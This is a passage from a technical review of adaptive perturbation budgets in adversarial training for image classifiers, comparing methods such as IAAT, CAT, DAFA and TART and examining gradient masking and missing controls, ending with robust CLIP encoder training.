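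- If the attack at ε + γ succeeds but another attack at ε fails, the candidate is ε.
- If both attacks succeed, the candidate is ε − γ.

The stored budget then moves a fraction β of the way to the candidate:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon+\beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{candidate}}$$

With β = 0.1 and a step of one brightness level, an image with a stored budget of 8 has three possible outcomes:

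| Attack at 9 | Attack at 8 | Candidate | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not needed | 9 | 8.1 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 8 | 8 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 7 | 7.9 |

Balaji and colleagues used a step of 1.9 levels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the first attack would be at 9.9 and the new budget would be 8.19. Budgets change slowly under this rule. At 0.19 levels per epoch, an image's budget takes 43 epochs to rise from 8 to 16. If an image's margin stayed at 2, its budget would take about 32 epochs to fall from 8 to 2, and until then the image would train at a budget above its margin.

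After setting the budget, the program attacks the image again with that budget and trains the model on the result. If the model misclassifies the unaltered image, the program trains it on that image instead, as MMA training does.

Each image therefore needs one or two trial attacks as well as the training attack. Fakorede and colleagues criticize IAAT and MMA training for their exhaustive searches, and *Self-Adaptive Perturbation Radii for Adversarial Training* describes a conflict between searching exactly and limiting computation. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues shortened the trial attacks to ten steps, compared with 30 for the training attack, and set a minimum budget of 4/255. Training a 152-layer network still took 94 hours on 128 GPUs.

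### The uniform warm-up

An untrained network's predictions are random, so nearly every trial attack succeeds and the budgets shrink. To prevent this, IAAT first gives every image the same budget for a few epochs. Unlike the ramps described earlier, this warm-up uses the full budget from the start. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it lasted five epochs at 8/255 for ResNet-18 and ten for a wide network, and on ImageNet, 30 epochs at 16/255.

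The warm-up takes only 10 of the 110 epochs but has a large effect. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 89.6% to 87.3% and raised accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 from 38.1% to 41.2%. For the wide network on CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 68.8% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 24.4%. These differences suggest that the final budgets depend on their starting values as well as on the images.

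### IAAT's results

The next table compares IAAT with training at a fixed 8/255. The attack is 1,000-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
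| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.6% | 68.8% | 25.5% | 24.4% |

Clean accuracy rises by about four points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100, while robust accuracy changes by less than three points. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions also rises, from 73.7% to 78.8%. The wide network's gain under attack on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because its accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from a second copy of the model falls from 62.8% to 58.2%.

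The average budget settled at around 11/255, so a smaller average budget does not explain the higher clean accuracy. Some images ended well above 8/255 and others below it. Smaller budgets for difficult images may explain the gain, but training on misclassified images without an attack could also raise clean accuracy. Balaji and colleagues did not report results for a fixed-budget model that left misclassified images unattacked.

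On ImageNet, IAAT gives up much more robustness at the largest budget. These are the results for a ResNet-50, with the fixed budget set to 16/255:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| IAAT | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

IAAT gains almost 12 points of clean accuracy and loses 13 points at 16/255. Its expected robustness up to 16/255 is 49.7%, compared with 47.0% for the fixed budget. But Balaji and colleagues did not train an ImageNet model at a smaller fixed budget. A model trained at 8/255 would probably also do better on clean images and worse at 16/255, so the experiment cannot show that per-example budgets were necessary.

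The ImageNet attacks were also easier to withstand than usual, because each one targeted a single randomly chosen class. At 4/255, these attacks lowered the fixed-budget model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. An attack that allowed any wrong class would probably lower all these scores.

Hardy and colleagues applied the same kind of rule, IAAT, to income and credit records. Models trained at a fixed budget were more robust than IAAT models to attacks within that budget, but their robustness fell faster beyond it. On two of the three datasets, IAAT reduced ordinary accuracy about as much as a moderate fixed budget, between 0.05 and 0.1.

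### Whether IAAT beats the fixed-budget curve

Balaji and colleagues report that IAAT combines clean and robust accuracy better than any of their models trained at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The comparison is fair within that experiment, but the fixed-budget models were weak. The next table adds two ResNet-18s that Pang and colleagues trained with early stopping and a larger weight decay. The second also stops each training attack soon after it first fools the model, so it adjusts the attack's strength to each image, but differently from IAAT.

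| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, ten steps | Strongest attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues, fixed 8/255 | 83.2% | 43.8% | 42.4% (PGD, 1,000 steps) |
| Balaji and colleagues, IAAT | 87.3% | 43.1% | 41.2% (PGD, 1,000 steps) |
| Pang and colleagues, fixed 8/255 | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% (AutoAttack) |
| Pang and colleagues, attacks stopped early | 86.5% | 52.7% | 46.6% (AutoAttack) |

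Both research groups ran ten-step PGD with five random restarts. With a fixed budget, the better training recipe raises robust accuracy by almost ten points and lowers clean accuracy by less than one. Under the same attack, IAAT is ten points less robust than the fixed-budget model trained with that recipe. IAAT also has no clear advantage over TRADES, which had similar clean accuracy and slightly higher accuracy under PGD with β = 1 on the same type of network.

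Per-example budgets may still be useful, since early stopping might improve IAAT by just as much. The model with shortened attacks gained four points of clean accuracy over its own baseline, about the same as IAAT. It lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy under ten-step PGD but 1.9 under AutoAttack, so IAAT's loss of robust accuracy may also be larger than its PGD scores suggest. Settling the question would require using AutoAttack to test an early-stopped IAAT model against early-stopped models trained at a full range of fixed budgets. Pang and colleagues tested only one fixed budget.

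### How CAT sets a budget and a label

Cheng and colleagues designed CAT to need no extra attacks. (Curriculum adversarial training, an unrelated method that gradually adds attack steps, has the same abbreviation.) Every image starts with a budget of zero. At each update, the program attacks the image at its stored budget plus 0.005, or about 1.3/255, and also trains on the result. If the attack fails, the stored budget rises by 0.005, up to a cap of 8/255; otherwise it stays the same.

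An image that withstands every attack reaches the cap after seven updates. If another image can withstand changes only up to 0.022, its budget rises in steps of 0.005 to 0.020, then stays there because the next attack, at 0.025, succeeds. The budget can never fall, even if the image's margin later shrinks.

In the version that Cheng and colleagues published in 2022, a successful attack instead resets the stored budget to zero, which is meant to make the model more robust around that image. In the same example, the budget climbs to 0.020, drops to zero when the attack at 0.025 succeeds, and starts climbing again.

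CAT also changes the label the model should learn. If an attack moves an image exactly to the boundary between two classes, Cheng and colleagues argue, a perfect model would give each class a probability of 50%, so training should not demand 100% for the original class. They use label smoothing, which moves some of the label's probability away from the correct class:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

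Here y_i is the original label, ε_i the image's budget and u a random set of class probabilities. With c = 10, an image with a budget of 0.02 has 20% of its label replaced by u, and an image at the cap has 31% replaced. On average u gives every class the same probability, so on CIFAR-10 the correct class of an image at the cap keeps an average of about 72% of the label's probability.

The theoretical argument for CAT is a bound on the error on new inputs that grows with the average of one divided by the margin, so the smallest margins matter most. Margins of 1 and 9 have the same mean as two margins of 5, but their average inverse is 0.56 instead of 0.2. The bound therefore gives more weight to images near the boundary than MMA training does. Its margin covers changes to the model's output as well as to the image, and the theorem applies only to models that make no errors on the training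 set. The theorem therefore supports the general aim of protecting images near the boundary, but does not show that CAT's update rule achieves it.

### CAT's reported accuracy

Cheng and colleagues used CAT to train two wide networks on CIFAR-10, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with an added term that widens the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any wrong class. The table compares their results with those of earlier methods at 8/255. The C&W attack is a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that stays within the l-infinity budget and compares class scores directly.

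| Training | Clean | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 87.3% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| CAT, cross-entropy loss | 93.5% | 73.4% | 61.9% |
| CAT, mixed loss | 89.6% | 73.2% | 71.7% |

The paper's introduction cites 93.5% clean accuracy, 73% under PGD and 71% under C&W as if one model had achieved all three. The model with 93.5% clean accuracy scored only 61.9% under C&W.

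That model's 11-point gap between the two attacks is a warning sign of gradient masking. The gap is even larger for the VGG-16 models in the 2022 version, which faced both attacks with 1,000 steps and 20 restarts:

| Training, VGG-16 | Clean | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 80.3% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 38.0% | 38.9% |
| CAT | 85.4% | 75.2% | 50.1% |

The two attacks agree to within a point for the other methods but differ by 25 points for CAT. CAT's robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.1%, and a stronger attack could lower it further. Cheng and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by adding steps and restarts, plotting the loss and transferring adversarial examples from ordinary models. Extra steps do not help much if PGD follows the loss gradient in the wrong direction. The transferred examples were also a weak test, since the wide CAT network classified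 88.7% of them correctly.

Cheng and colleagues themselves remark that adaptive budgets alone do not work well. They suggest that each budget biases the loss differently if the labels stay the same. Their ablation, which removes parts of the method from the VGG-16 model, gives these results:

| Training, VGG-16 | Clean | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Label smoothing only | 80.3% | 43.0% |
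| Per-example budgets only | 87.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 84.2% | 75.5% |

Per-example budgets alone raise clean accuracy by almost eight points and robust accuracy by two, which is similar to IAAT's result. Robust accuracy jumps to 75.5% only when the two parts are combined, and the ablation measures it with PGD, which overestimated CAT's robustness by at least 25 points.

Softer labels seem unlikely to produce a real gain of this size, given Pang and colleagues' results. They smoothed the labels by a constant 0.3, almost exactly CAT's amount at the cap, while training at a fixed 8/255. ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.5% to 49.2%. Bilateral adversarial training also softens labels, and its reported robustness did not hold under AutoAttack.

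No one appears to have published an AutoAttack test of CAT. In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) list CAT's 73.4% accuracy under PGD beside other methods' results, but they did not test CAT themselves. Until someone runs AutoAttack on CAT, that figure should not count as its robust accuracy.

### An independent comparison

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, retrained both methods and tested them with a wider set of attacks. They used VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 0.024, or about 6/255. They ran 110 attacks on each image, made with 22 losses on the model itself and on four others. Some losses targeted each class in turn, the kind of attack that exposed MMA-32. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if every attack failed.

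| Training | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy loss | All 110 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 81.8% | 62.3% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 87.5% | 62.2% | 56.4% |
| IAAT | 87.1% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| CAT | 88.4% | 62.7% | 56.4% |

CAT no longer has a large lead in robustness, even under ordinary PGD. CAT and IAAT still have clearly higher clean accuracy than the fixed budget, with about the same robust accuracy, but so does TRADES. IAAT's 1.3-point lead over the fixed budget is too small to be strong evidence from a single comparison.

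These results do not directly re-test the published CAT models. Xia and colleagues' CAT network scored 62.7% under PGD at about 6/255, while Cheng and colleagues reported 75.2% for the same type of network even though the budget was larger, at 8/255, so the training must have differed in some way that matters. Xia and colleagues also define PGD with a step of ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches the edge of the ball only if it moves in the same direction every time. Stronger attacks might lower all four scores, and the ranking could change at 8/255.

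Xia and colleagues also describe how PGD can raise the loss without changing the prediction, which they call a gradient trap. Suppose one attack lowers the probability of "bird" to 30% and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, giving each about 8%. The cross-entropy loss is 1.20, but the model still predicts "bird". A second attack leaves "bird" at 45% and raises "deer" to 50%, so the model predicts "deer", although the loss is only 0.80. Maximizing cross-entropy alone would therefore select the first attack, which fails. Xia and colleagues found the first pattern, in which no single class dominates, among the failed attacks that raised the loss most.

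None of the models was robust to l-1 attacks, a different kind of attack that can concentrate large changes on a few pixels. When Xia and colleagues added these attacks, accuracy fell to 3.5% for the fixed budget, 2.1% for IAAT and 0.7% for CAT.

### When failed attacks raise the wrong budgets

Gradient masking can lead IAAT and CAT to set an image's budget too high, because it can make an attack fail and both methods treat a failed attack as a sign that the image can withstand a larger budget. Suppose an image has a true margin of 3 levels and a stored budget of 8. IAAT's trial attack at 9.9 misses the adversarial examples, and the budget rises to 8.19. After 50 such epochs the budget is 17.5, but the margin may still be 3, because the training attack also misses the adversarial examples and training therefore does little to widen the margin.

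Masking also harms training at a fixed budget, but it cannot change the budget there. When trial attacks set the budget, each failed attack raises it, and a higher budget can make masking more likely. Catastrophic overfitting is the clearest example. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, FGSM training gave 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 but collapsed to zero at 8/255. A method that used FGSM for its trial attacks could raise budgets to the level where this collapse occurs, after which nearly every trial attack would fail and raise them further.

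Ten-step PGD is much less prone to this collapse, which is not known to have occurred in either IAAT or CAT. CAT also caps its stored budgets at 8/255, whereas IAAT's published CIFAR settings include no upper limit. But CAT's label smoothing could create its own feedback loop. A higher budget softens the label, which can make PGD less effective, so the attack fails more often and the budget rises again. This would explain why smoothing and per-example budgets add little separately but seem to add almost 40 points together, though Cheng and colleagues' experiments do not test this explanation.

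Budgets can also get stuck at low values. If the model misclassifies an image early in training, IAAT lowers the image's budget, and training on weaker attacks does less to move the decision boundary away from it. The model then keeps misclassifying the image under trial attacks, so the budget stays low even if the model could have learned to resist larger perturbations. IAAT is less robust without a warm-up, which is consistent with this explanation.

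Using a different model to assess the images can weaken both loops. Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, adjust each budget using a separate network that has had only ordinary training. Misleading gradients in the robust model should then affect its training budgets less, but the budgets now depend on how well an ordinary network can predict what a robust one could learn. Yang and Xu report much better clean accuracy than strong baselines.

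## Setting budgets from loss, confidence, geometry or class

IAAT and CAT find each image's budget by attacking the image and checking whether the attack succeeds. Setting the budget from information already available, such as the model's confidence or the image's class, takes less computation.

### Budgets from confidence

Fakorede and colleagues start from the gap between the probability that the model gives the correct class and the highest probability it gives any wrong class:

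$$d_i=p_{y}(x_i)-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i=e^{\alpha d_i}\cdot\frac{8}{255}$$

An image with a gap of zero keeps a budget of 8/255. Images that the model classifies confidently and correctly get larger budgets, and misclassified images get smaller ones. With α = 0.58, the setting for PGD training on CIFAR-10, the formula allows budgets from 4.5/255 to 14.3/255. In a trained ResNet-18, the budgets ranged from 4.6/255 to 14.1/255. The only extra computation is one prediction per image.

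A second version replaces the gap with the spread of all class probabilities around the correct class's probability. This spread is never negative, so every image gets a budget of at least 8/255.

The argument for both versions is that an image with a high loss also has a steep gradient, so a given budget raises its loss more. Images the model is confident about would then need larger budgets to produce useful adversarial examples. The proof treats the loss as linear within the ball and assumes that the image with the higher loss always has the larger gradient. The second assumption can fail in a deep network, where the gradient also depends on how sharply the output reacts to the image. Even if both assumptions hold, the proof shows only how the loss grows, not which budgets make the finished model more robust.

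Fakorede and colleagues train at 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and apply the formula only after that. This low-budget start needs its own baseline. They didn't run one with a fixed budget, but they tried α = 0.1, which keeps every later budget between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255. They tested a wide network on CIFAR-10 with attacks at 8/255.

| First 80 epochs | Later budgets | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
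|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 86.2% | 56.2% | 51.9% |
| Formula, α = 0.58 | Formula, α = 0.58 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 53.9% |
| 4/255 | Formula, α = 0.1 | 88.9% | 56.3% | 51.7% |
| 4/255 | Formula, α = 0.58 | 86.9% | 59.2% | 54.2% |
| 4/255 | Formula, α = 1.2 | 83.8% | 59.7% | 53.5% |

The good clean accuracy comes from the low-budget start. With nearly uniform budgets, the start adds 2.7 points of clean accuracy and leaves AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged. Raising α to 0.58 then lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises AutoAttack accuracy by 2.5. The published comparison, between the first and fourth rows, shows no loss of clean accuracy because the gain from the low-budget start offsets the loss from raising α.

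With TRADES, the low start seems to help robustness too. AutoAttack accuracy rises from 53.1% with a fixed budget to 53.8% with the low start and α = 0.1, then to 54.4% at the chosen α of 0.42. About half the gain is therefore already present at α = 0.1, where the budgets don't differ much between images.

### Controlling for the average budget

The gain under AutoAttack is real, but it may have little to do with which images get the larger budgets, because the method also raises the average budget. A network classifies most of its training images correctly, so most gaps are positive and most budgets exceed 8/255. If three-quarters of the images have a gap of 0.5 and the rest have a gap of −0.2, their budgets are 10.7/255 and 7.1/255, and the average is 9.8/255.

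Uniform budgets of about that size also raise robust accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, PGD training at 9.6/255 gained one point of robust accuracy over training at 8/255 and lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy. The formula without the low-budget start gained 2.0 points and lost 1.8. The networks and training recipes differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a larger average budget could explain a good part of the formula's gain.

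The best control would be to compute the budgets as usual and then shuffle them among the images in each batch. This would preserve the average, spread and schedule of the budgets and remove only the match between image and budget. Training on every image at the average budget would be simpler, but it would also remove the spread. Fakorede and colleagues report neither control.

The second version, which lacks the low-budget start, provides weak evidence that the match does matter. It reaches almost the same AutoAttack accuracy as the first (53.8% against 53.9%), but its clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower. The largest budgets are similar in both versions, and the main difference is that the second never goes below 8/255 for images the model gets wrong. The evidence is weak because the second version's average budget is also higher.

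### Ranking images within a batch

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, hold the average fixed. Their method, Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG), uses single-step attacks and ranks the images in each batch by the probability the model gives the correct class. An image with rank r gets

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}+\frac{2}{255}\big[\tanh(r_i-8)-\tanh(120-r_i)\big]$$

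In a batch of 128, about eight images get 4/255, about eight get 12/255, and nearly all the others get 8/255. The larger budgets are meant for the confident images, so the ranks must run from least to most confident. The paper's text describes the opposite order, which would reverse the rule. In either order, the increases and reductions cancel, and ranking adds little computation.

DDG also changes the labels and adds a smoothing penalty, so its overall score is weak evidence about the budgets. On CIFAR-10 it beats TDAT, the single-step method it builds on, by 3.9 points under 50-step PGD (59.3% against 55.4%), but this lead is probably due to gradient masking because both methods score 48.1% under AutoAttack. Adding the budget rule back to a version of DDG without it raises clean accuracy from 81.7% to 82.7% and C&W accuracy from 49.6% to 49.9%, but Zhao and colleagues did not run AutoAttack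 on that comparison.

A more informative preliminary experiment sorted each batch into 32 groups by confidence and changed the budget of one group at a time, leaving the others at 8/255. Lowering the least confident group's budget to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and accuracy under ten-step PGD and C&W by 0.5 and 0.4 points. The average budget fell by only 0.125/255. At the rate Tsipras and colleagues measured for uniform budgets, this reduction would add about 0.2 points of clean accuracy, so the choice of images seems to matter. The gains in robust accuracy are too small to rely on without testing against a stronger attack.

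Raising budgets produced the opposite pattern. Groups of high-confidence images tolerated a budget of 12/255 and became slightly more robust, sometimes with lower clean accuracy. The same increase for low-confidence images could cause catastrophic overfitting, even though it affected only four images in each batch.

### Stopping just past the boundary

Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, combine a limit for each image with a global limit that changes during training. They designed the method for datasets in which most images have no label, and a separately trained model supplies the missing labels. For an image with label y, the target is

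$$\varepsilon_i=\max\Big\{\varepsilon\le\varepsilon_{\max}(t)\;:\;\max_k s_k(x_i^{\text{adv}})-s_y(x_i^{\text{adv}})\le\rho\Big\}$$

Here s denotes softened class probabilities, and x_i^adv is the adversarial example at budget ε. The difference between the two scores is zero while the model classifies the example correctly and grows as the example moves into a wrong class. The threshold ρ starts at 0.05, so the example can cross the boundary only slightly.

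Solving this exactly would require a new attack for every candidate budget. Ye and colleagues instead run PGD once at the global limit, then use three steps of binary search along the straight line back to the original image. With a limit of 8 levels, the search might find that 4 is acceptable but 6 and 5 are too far, and then use 5. An image that withstands the whole attack keeps a budget of 8, and one that the model already gets clearly wrong drops to 1. The three extra predictions lengthen an epoch by about 6%.

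The global limit rises steadily from zero to 10/255 at epoch 70, then drops to 8/255 for the last 30 epochs. Training still uses the larger attack on images with small limits, because the best setting puts 40% of the robustness penalty on the shortened example and 60% on the full one. The next results are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with 8% of the images labeled.

| Global limit | Per-example limit | Clean | AutoAttack |
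|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 throughout | No | 82.7% | 50.7% |
| 8/255 throughout | Yes | 82.8% | 50.9% |
| Linear ramp to 8/255 | No | 83.3% | 50.7% |
| Linear ramp to 8/255 | Yes | 83.9% | 50.5% |
| Up to 10/255, then 8/255 | No | 82.5% | 50.9% |
| Up to 10/255, then 8/255 | Yes | 83.3% | 51.2% |

This design separates the schedule from the per-example limits, which few studies do. The per-example limits change AutoAttack accuracy by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4 points under the three schedules, while repeated runs of one setting vary by up to 0.2. They raise clean accuracy slightly more, by up to 0.8 points. But they also lower the average perturbation, and no run reduced perturbations at random by the same amount.

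With all the labels, the method scores 84.7% clean and 51.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.6% and 50.6% for TRADES. The same comparison includes a newly trained CAT model, which scored 66.1% under twenty-step PGD but 16.8% under AutoAttack, so nearly all of its apparent lead came from gradient masking.

### Choosing images by the direction of the attack

TART, which Yi, Lai and Li (2026) present in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, uses the geometry of the data and does not use difficulty directly. They treat natural images as points on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. An adversarial perturbation then has a tangential part, which runs along the surface, and a normal part, which leaves it. In their view, training on perturbations that mostly leave the surface distorts the decision boundary and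 lowers clean accuracy.

To find the directions along the surface, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. Varying each number slightly and reconstructing the image gives 128 directions, which form the columns of a matrix A. The program attacks every image at 8/255 and measures the tangential part of the perturbation δ:

$$T_i=\big\|A_i(A_i^{\top}A_i)^{-1}A_i^{\top}\delta_i\big\|,\qquad \varepsilon_i=\begin{cases}8/255 & T_i\ge\text{batch median}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

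Each batch is half attacked images and half originals, so no second attack is necessary. Training takes 1.24 times as long as usual. Storage is a bigger burden, because keeping two 3,072-by-128 matrices for every CIFAR-10 image takes roughly 157 gigabytes in total at 32 bits per number. Precomputing the matrices also rules out random crops and flips, which would change the directions.

On CIFAR-10, TART raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and AutoAttack accuracy from 35.9% to 36.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, with a budget of 0.01, clean accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.2% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 25.3% to 25.1%. The CIFAR-10 baseline is very weak. Fakorede and colleagues' ordinary PGD model, a similar wide network trained with crops and flips, scored 16 points higher than that baseline under AutoAttack.

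TART also halves the average budget, and leaving half of each batch unaltered raises clean accuracy even if the images are not carefully chosen. When Tsipras and colleagues did that, clean accuracy rose by 5.1 points and robust accuracy fell by 4.3. TART lost no robustness on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it picks the right half, or perhaps because the smaller average budget reduced robust overfitting, which is likely to be severe without crops and flips. A run that attacked a random half of each batch would help distinguish these explanations, but Yi and colleagues report none on real images.

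They did run a fair test of the direction on artificial data, using points on a hemisphere embedded in 100 to 400 dimensions, where the tangent directions are known exactly. One rule attacked the quarter of examples with the largest tangential parts and left the quarter with the smallest unaltered. The other rule did the reverse, with the same average budget. The first rule gave higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings, for example 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust against 91.9% and 57.5%. So the direction of the attack can matter when the surface is known. The test does not show whether an autoencoder finds the surface of real photographs well enough for this to help.

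The theoretical support is weaker. Yi and colleagues prove that a model's error rates on clean and attacked data differ by at most four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is close to its maximum of 1 whenever the distributions barely overlap, even if the perturbations are small. The bound is then about 4, which is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

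### Budgets for whole classes

Adversarial training leaves some classes much less robust than others. On CIFAR-10, the cat class is usually the least robust. Several methods give each class its own perturbation budget to reduce these differences, which is a different aim from raising average robustness.

*Fair Robust Learning* (FRL), the method of *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), starts from a robust model and repeatedly measures each class's boundary error (correct answers that an attack can overturn). It then updates the budget for class c:

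$$\varepsilon_c\leftarrow\varepsilon_c\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,(R_{\text{bndy}}(c)-\tau)\big)$$

Classes with a larger boundary error get larger budgets, up to a cap of 16/255. With τ at 5% or 7%, the formula as printed would raise every class's budget, because boundary errors average around 40%. The corresponding rule for loss weights first subtracts the average error, and the budget formula was probably meant to do the same. The method requires regular evaluation on 300 held-out images per class.

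*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) moves budget between classes. After 70 epochs, it computes p_i(j), the average probability that the model gives class j on images of class i. For every pair in which i is the harder class, meaning p_i(i) < p_j(j), it moves p_i(j)·p_j(j) from the weight of j to the weight of i. All weights start at 1, and a class with weight W trains at a budget of 8W/255. If the model gives cat images an average probability of 40% for cat and 20% for dog, and gives dog images 50% for dog, then 0.1 moves from the weight of dogs to the weight of cats. If these were the only two classes, cats would train at 8.8/255 and dogs at 7.2/255. Similar classes exchange the most, and the average budget over classes stays at 8/255. The calculation uses predictions that training already produces.

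Both methods also weight the loss of harder classes more heavily, and both papers test the two changes separately. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD for FRL and under a stronger adaptive version of AutoAttack for DAFA.

| Change | FRL, average | FRL, worst class | DAFA, average | DAFA, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 17.3% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| Class budgets only | 48.1% | 24.5% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
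| Loss weights only | 42.4% | 26.7% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Both | 47.3% | 30.5% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

In both FRL and DAFA, class budgets help the worst class, but loss weights help it more. FRL's budgets also raise average robust accuracy by 4.5 points, which a larger average budget alone might do. When DAFA holds the average budget constant, average accuracy doesn't rise, and the worst class gains 2.3 points, with run-to-run variation of about one point.

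Lee and colleagues also tested earlier methods on top of TRADES, under the same strong attack:

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| FRL | 83.0% | 71.9% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 65.2% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| BAT | 87.2% | 74.0% | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

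*CFA* (2023) adjusts both the budget and the regularization for each class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that these adjustments are based on the class's robust accuracy on a validation set. CFA also averages the network's weights over training, which may explain its high average. BAT, from *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), perturbs each class just enough to bring its examples to the decision boundary.

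FRL's average here is five points below TRADES's, so its gain under PGD did not carry over. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) questions whether the larger budgets are needed. It adds small harmful changes to the network's weights during training, keeps the budget unchanged, and reports better average and worst-class accuracy than FRL under AutoAttack.

The gains are modest on harder datasets. DAFA raises worst-class accuracy from 1.3% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100, a gain of about one test image. On STL-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs, it raises worst-class accuracy from 7.7% to 10.7% but lowers average accuracy by 1.4 points.

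### Whether hard examples need more or less

Confidence-based formulas give hard images smaller budgets, while FRL and DAFA give hard classes larger ones. Both choices can be right because a class budget mainly moves the boundary between two classes, while an image budget determines how much one hard image can distort that boundary.

Giving one class a larger budget can protect it at the expense of another. For example, the nearest clear cat might be at −4 on a number line and the nearest dog at 4. If cats have a budget of 3 and dogs a budget of 1, the boundary can be anywhere from −1 to 3. In the middle of that range, at 1, the cat has a margin of 5 and the dog a margin of 3. With equal budgets, the middle would be at 0 and both margins would be 4. Lee and colleagues saw this shift when they trained networks to tell birds from cats. Whichever class had the larger training budget did better,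 with and without an attack.

If there is also an odd-looking cat at 2, giving it a budget of 3 would require the boundary to be at 5 or beyond, past the nearest dog. With a budget of zero for that cat, a boundary at 2.5 still separates every cat from every dog. So it can make sense to raise the budget for cats in general and lower it for this one.

The two rules still conflict on average, because a hard class contains many images on which the model is unsure. If the typical gap is 0.2 for cats and 0.8 for cars, Fakorede and colleagues' formula gives cats about 9.0/255 and cars about 12.7/255. The formula could therefore raise average robustness while lowering it for the worst class, and their results would not show this because they are averaged over all classes. BAT gives some reason for concern, because it uses larger perturbations to bring easier classes just to the boundary, and it has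 the lowest worst-class robustness in the table along with the best clean accuracy. However, BAT also balances which wrong classes the attacks lead to, so the budgets may not be the cause.

Zhao and colleagues' warning about large budgets for unconfident images may apply mainly to single-step training. FRL allowed budgets of up to 16/255 for hard classes and reported no collapse, but it started from an already robust model.

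## Budgets for vision-language and language models

Every method discussed so far trains a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Large pretrained models complicate the choice of budget. An image-text encoder has to work on classes not used in training, and a language model takes words as input, which an attacker cannot change by a small fraction.

### CLIP at 2/255 and 4/255

CLIP is a pair of networks that turn pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space. To classify a picture, a program encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes. Systems that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, reuse CLIP's image encoder and pass its output to a language model.

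The budget for the image encoder is still an l-infinity limit on pixel changes, but the training loss can differ. An earlier method, TeCoA, runs ordinary adversarial training with the ImageNet class names as phrases. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which needs no labels:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

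Here φ is the new encoder and φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder. Training keeps φ's vector for every altered picture close to φ_orig's vector for the unaltered picture, so that systems built on CLIP can use φ without retraining.

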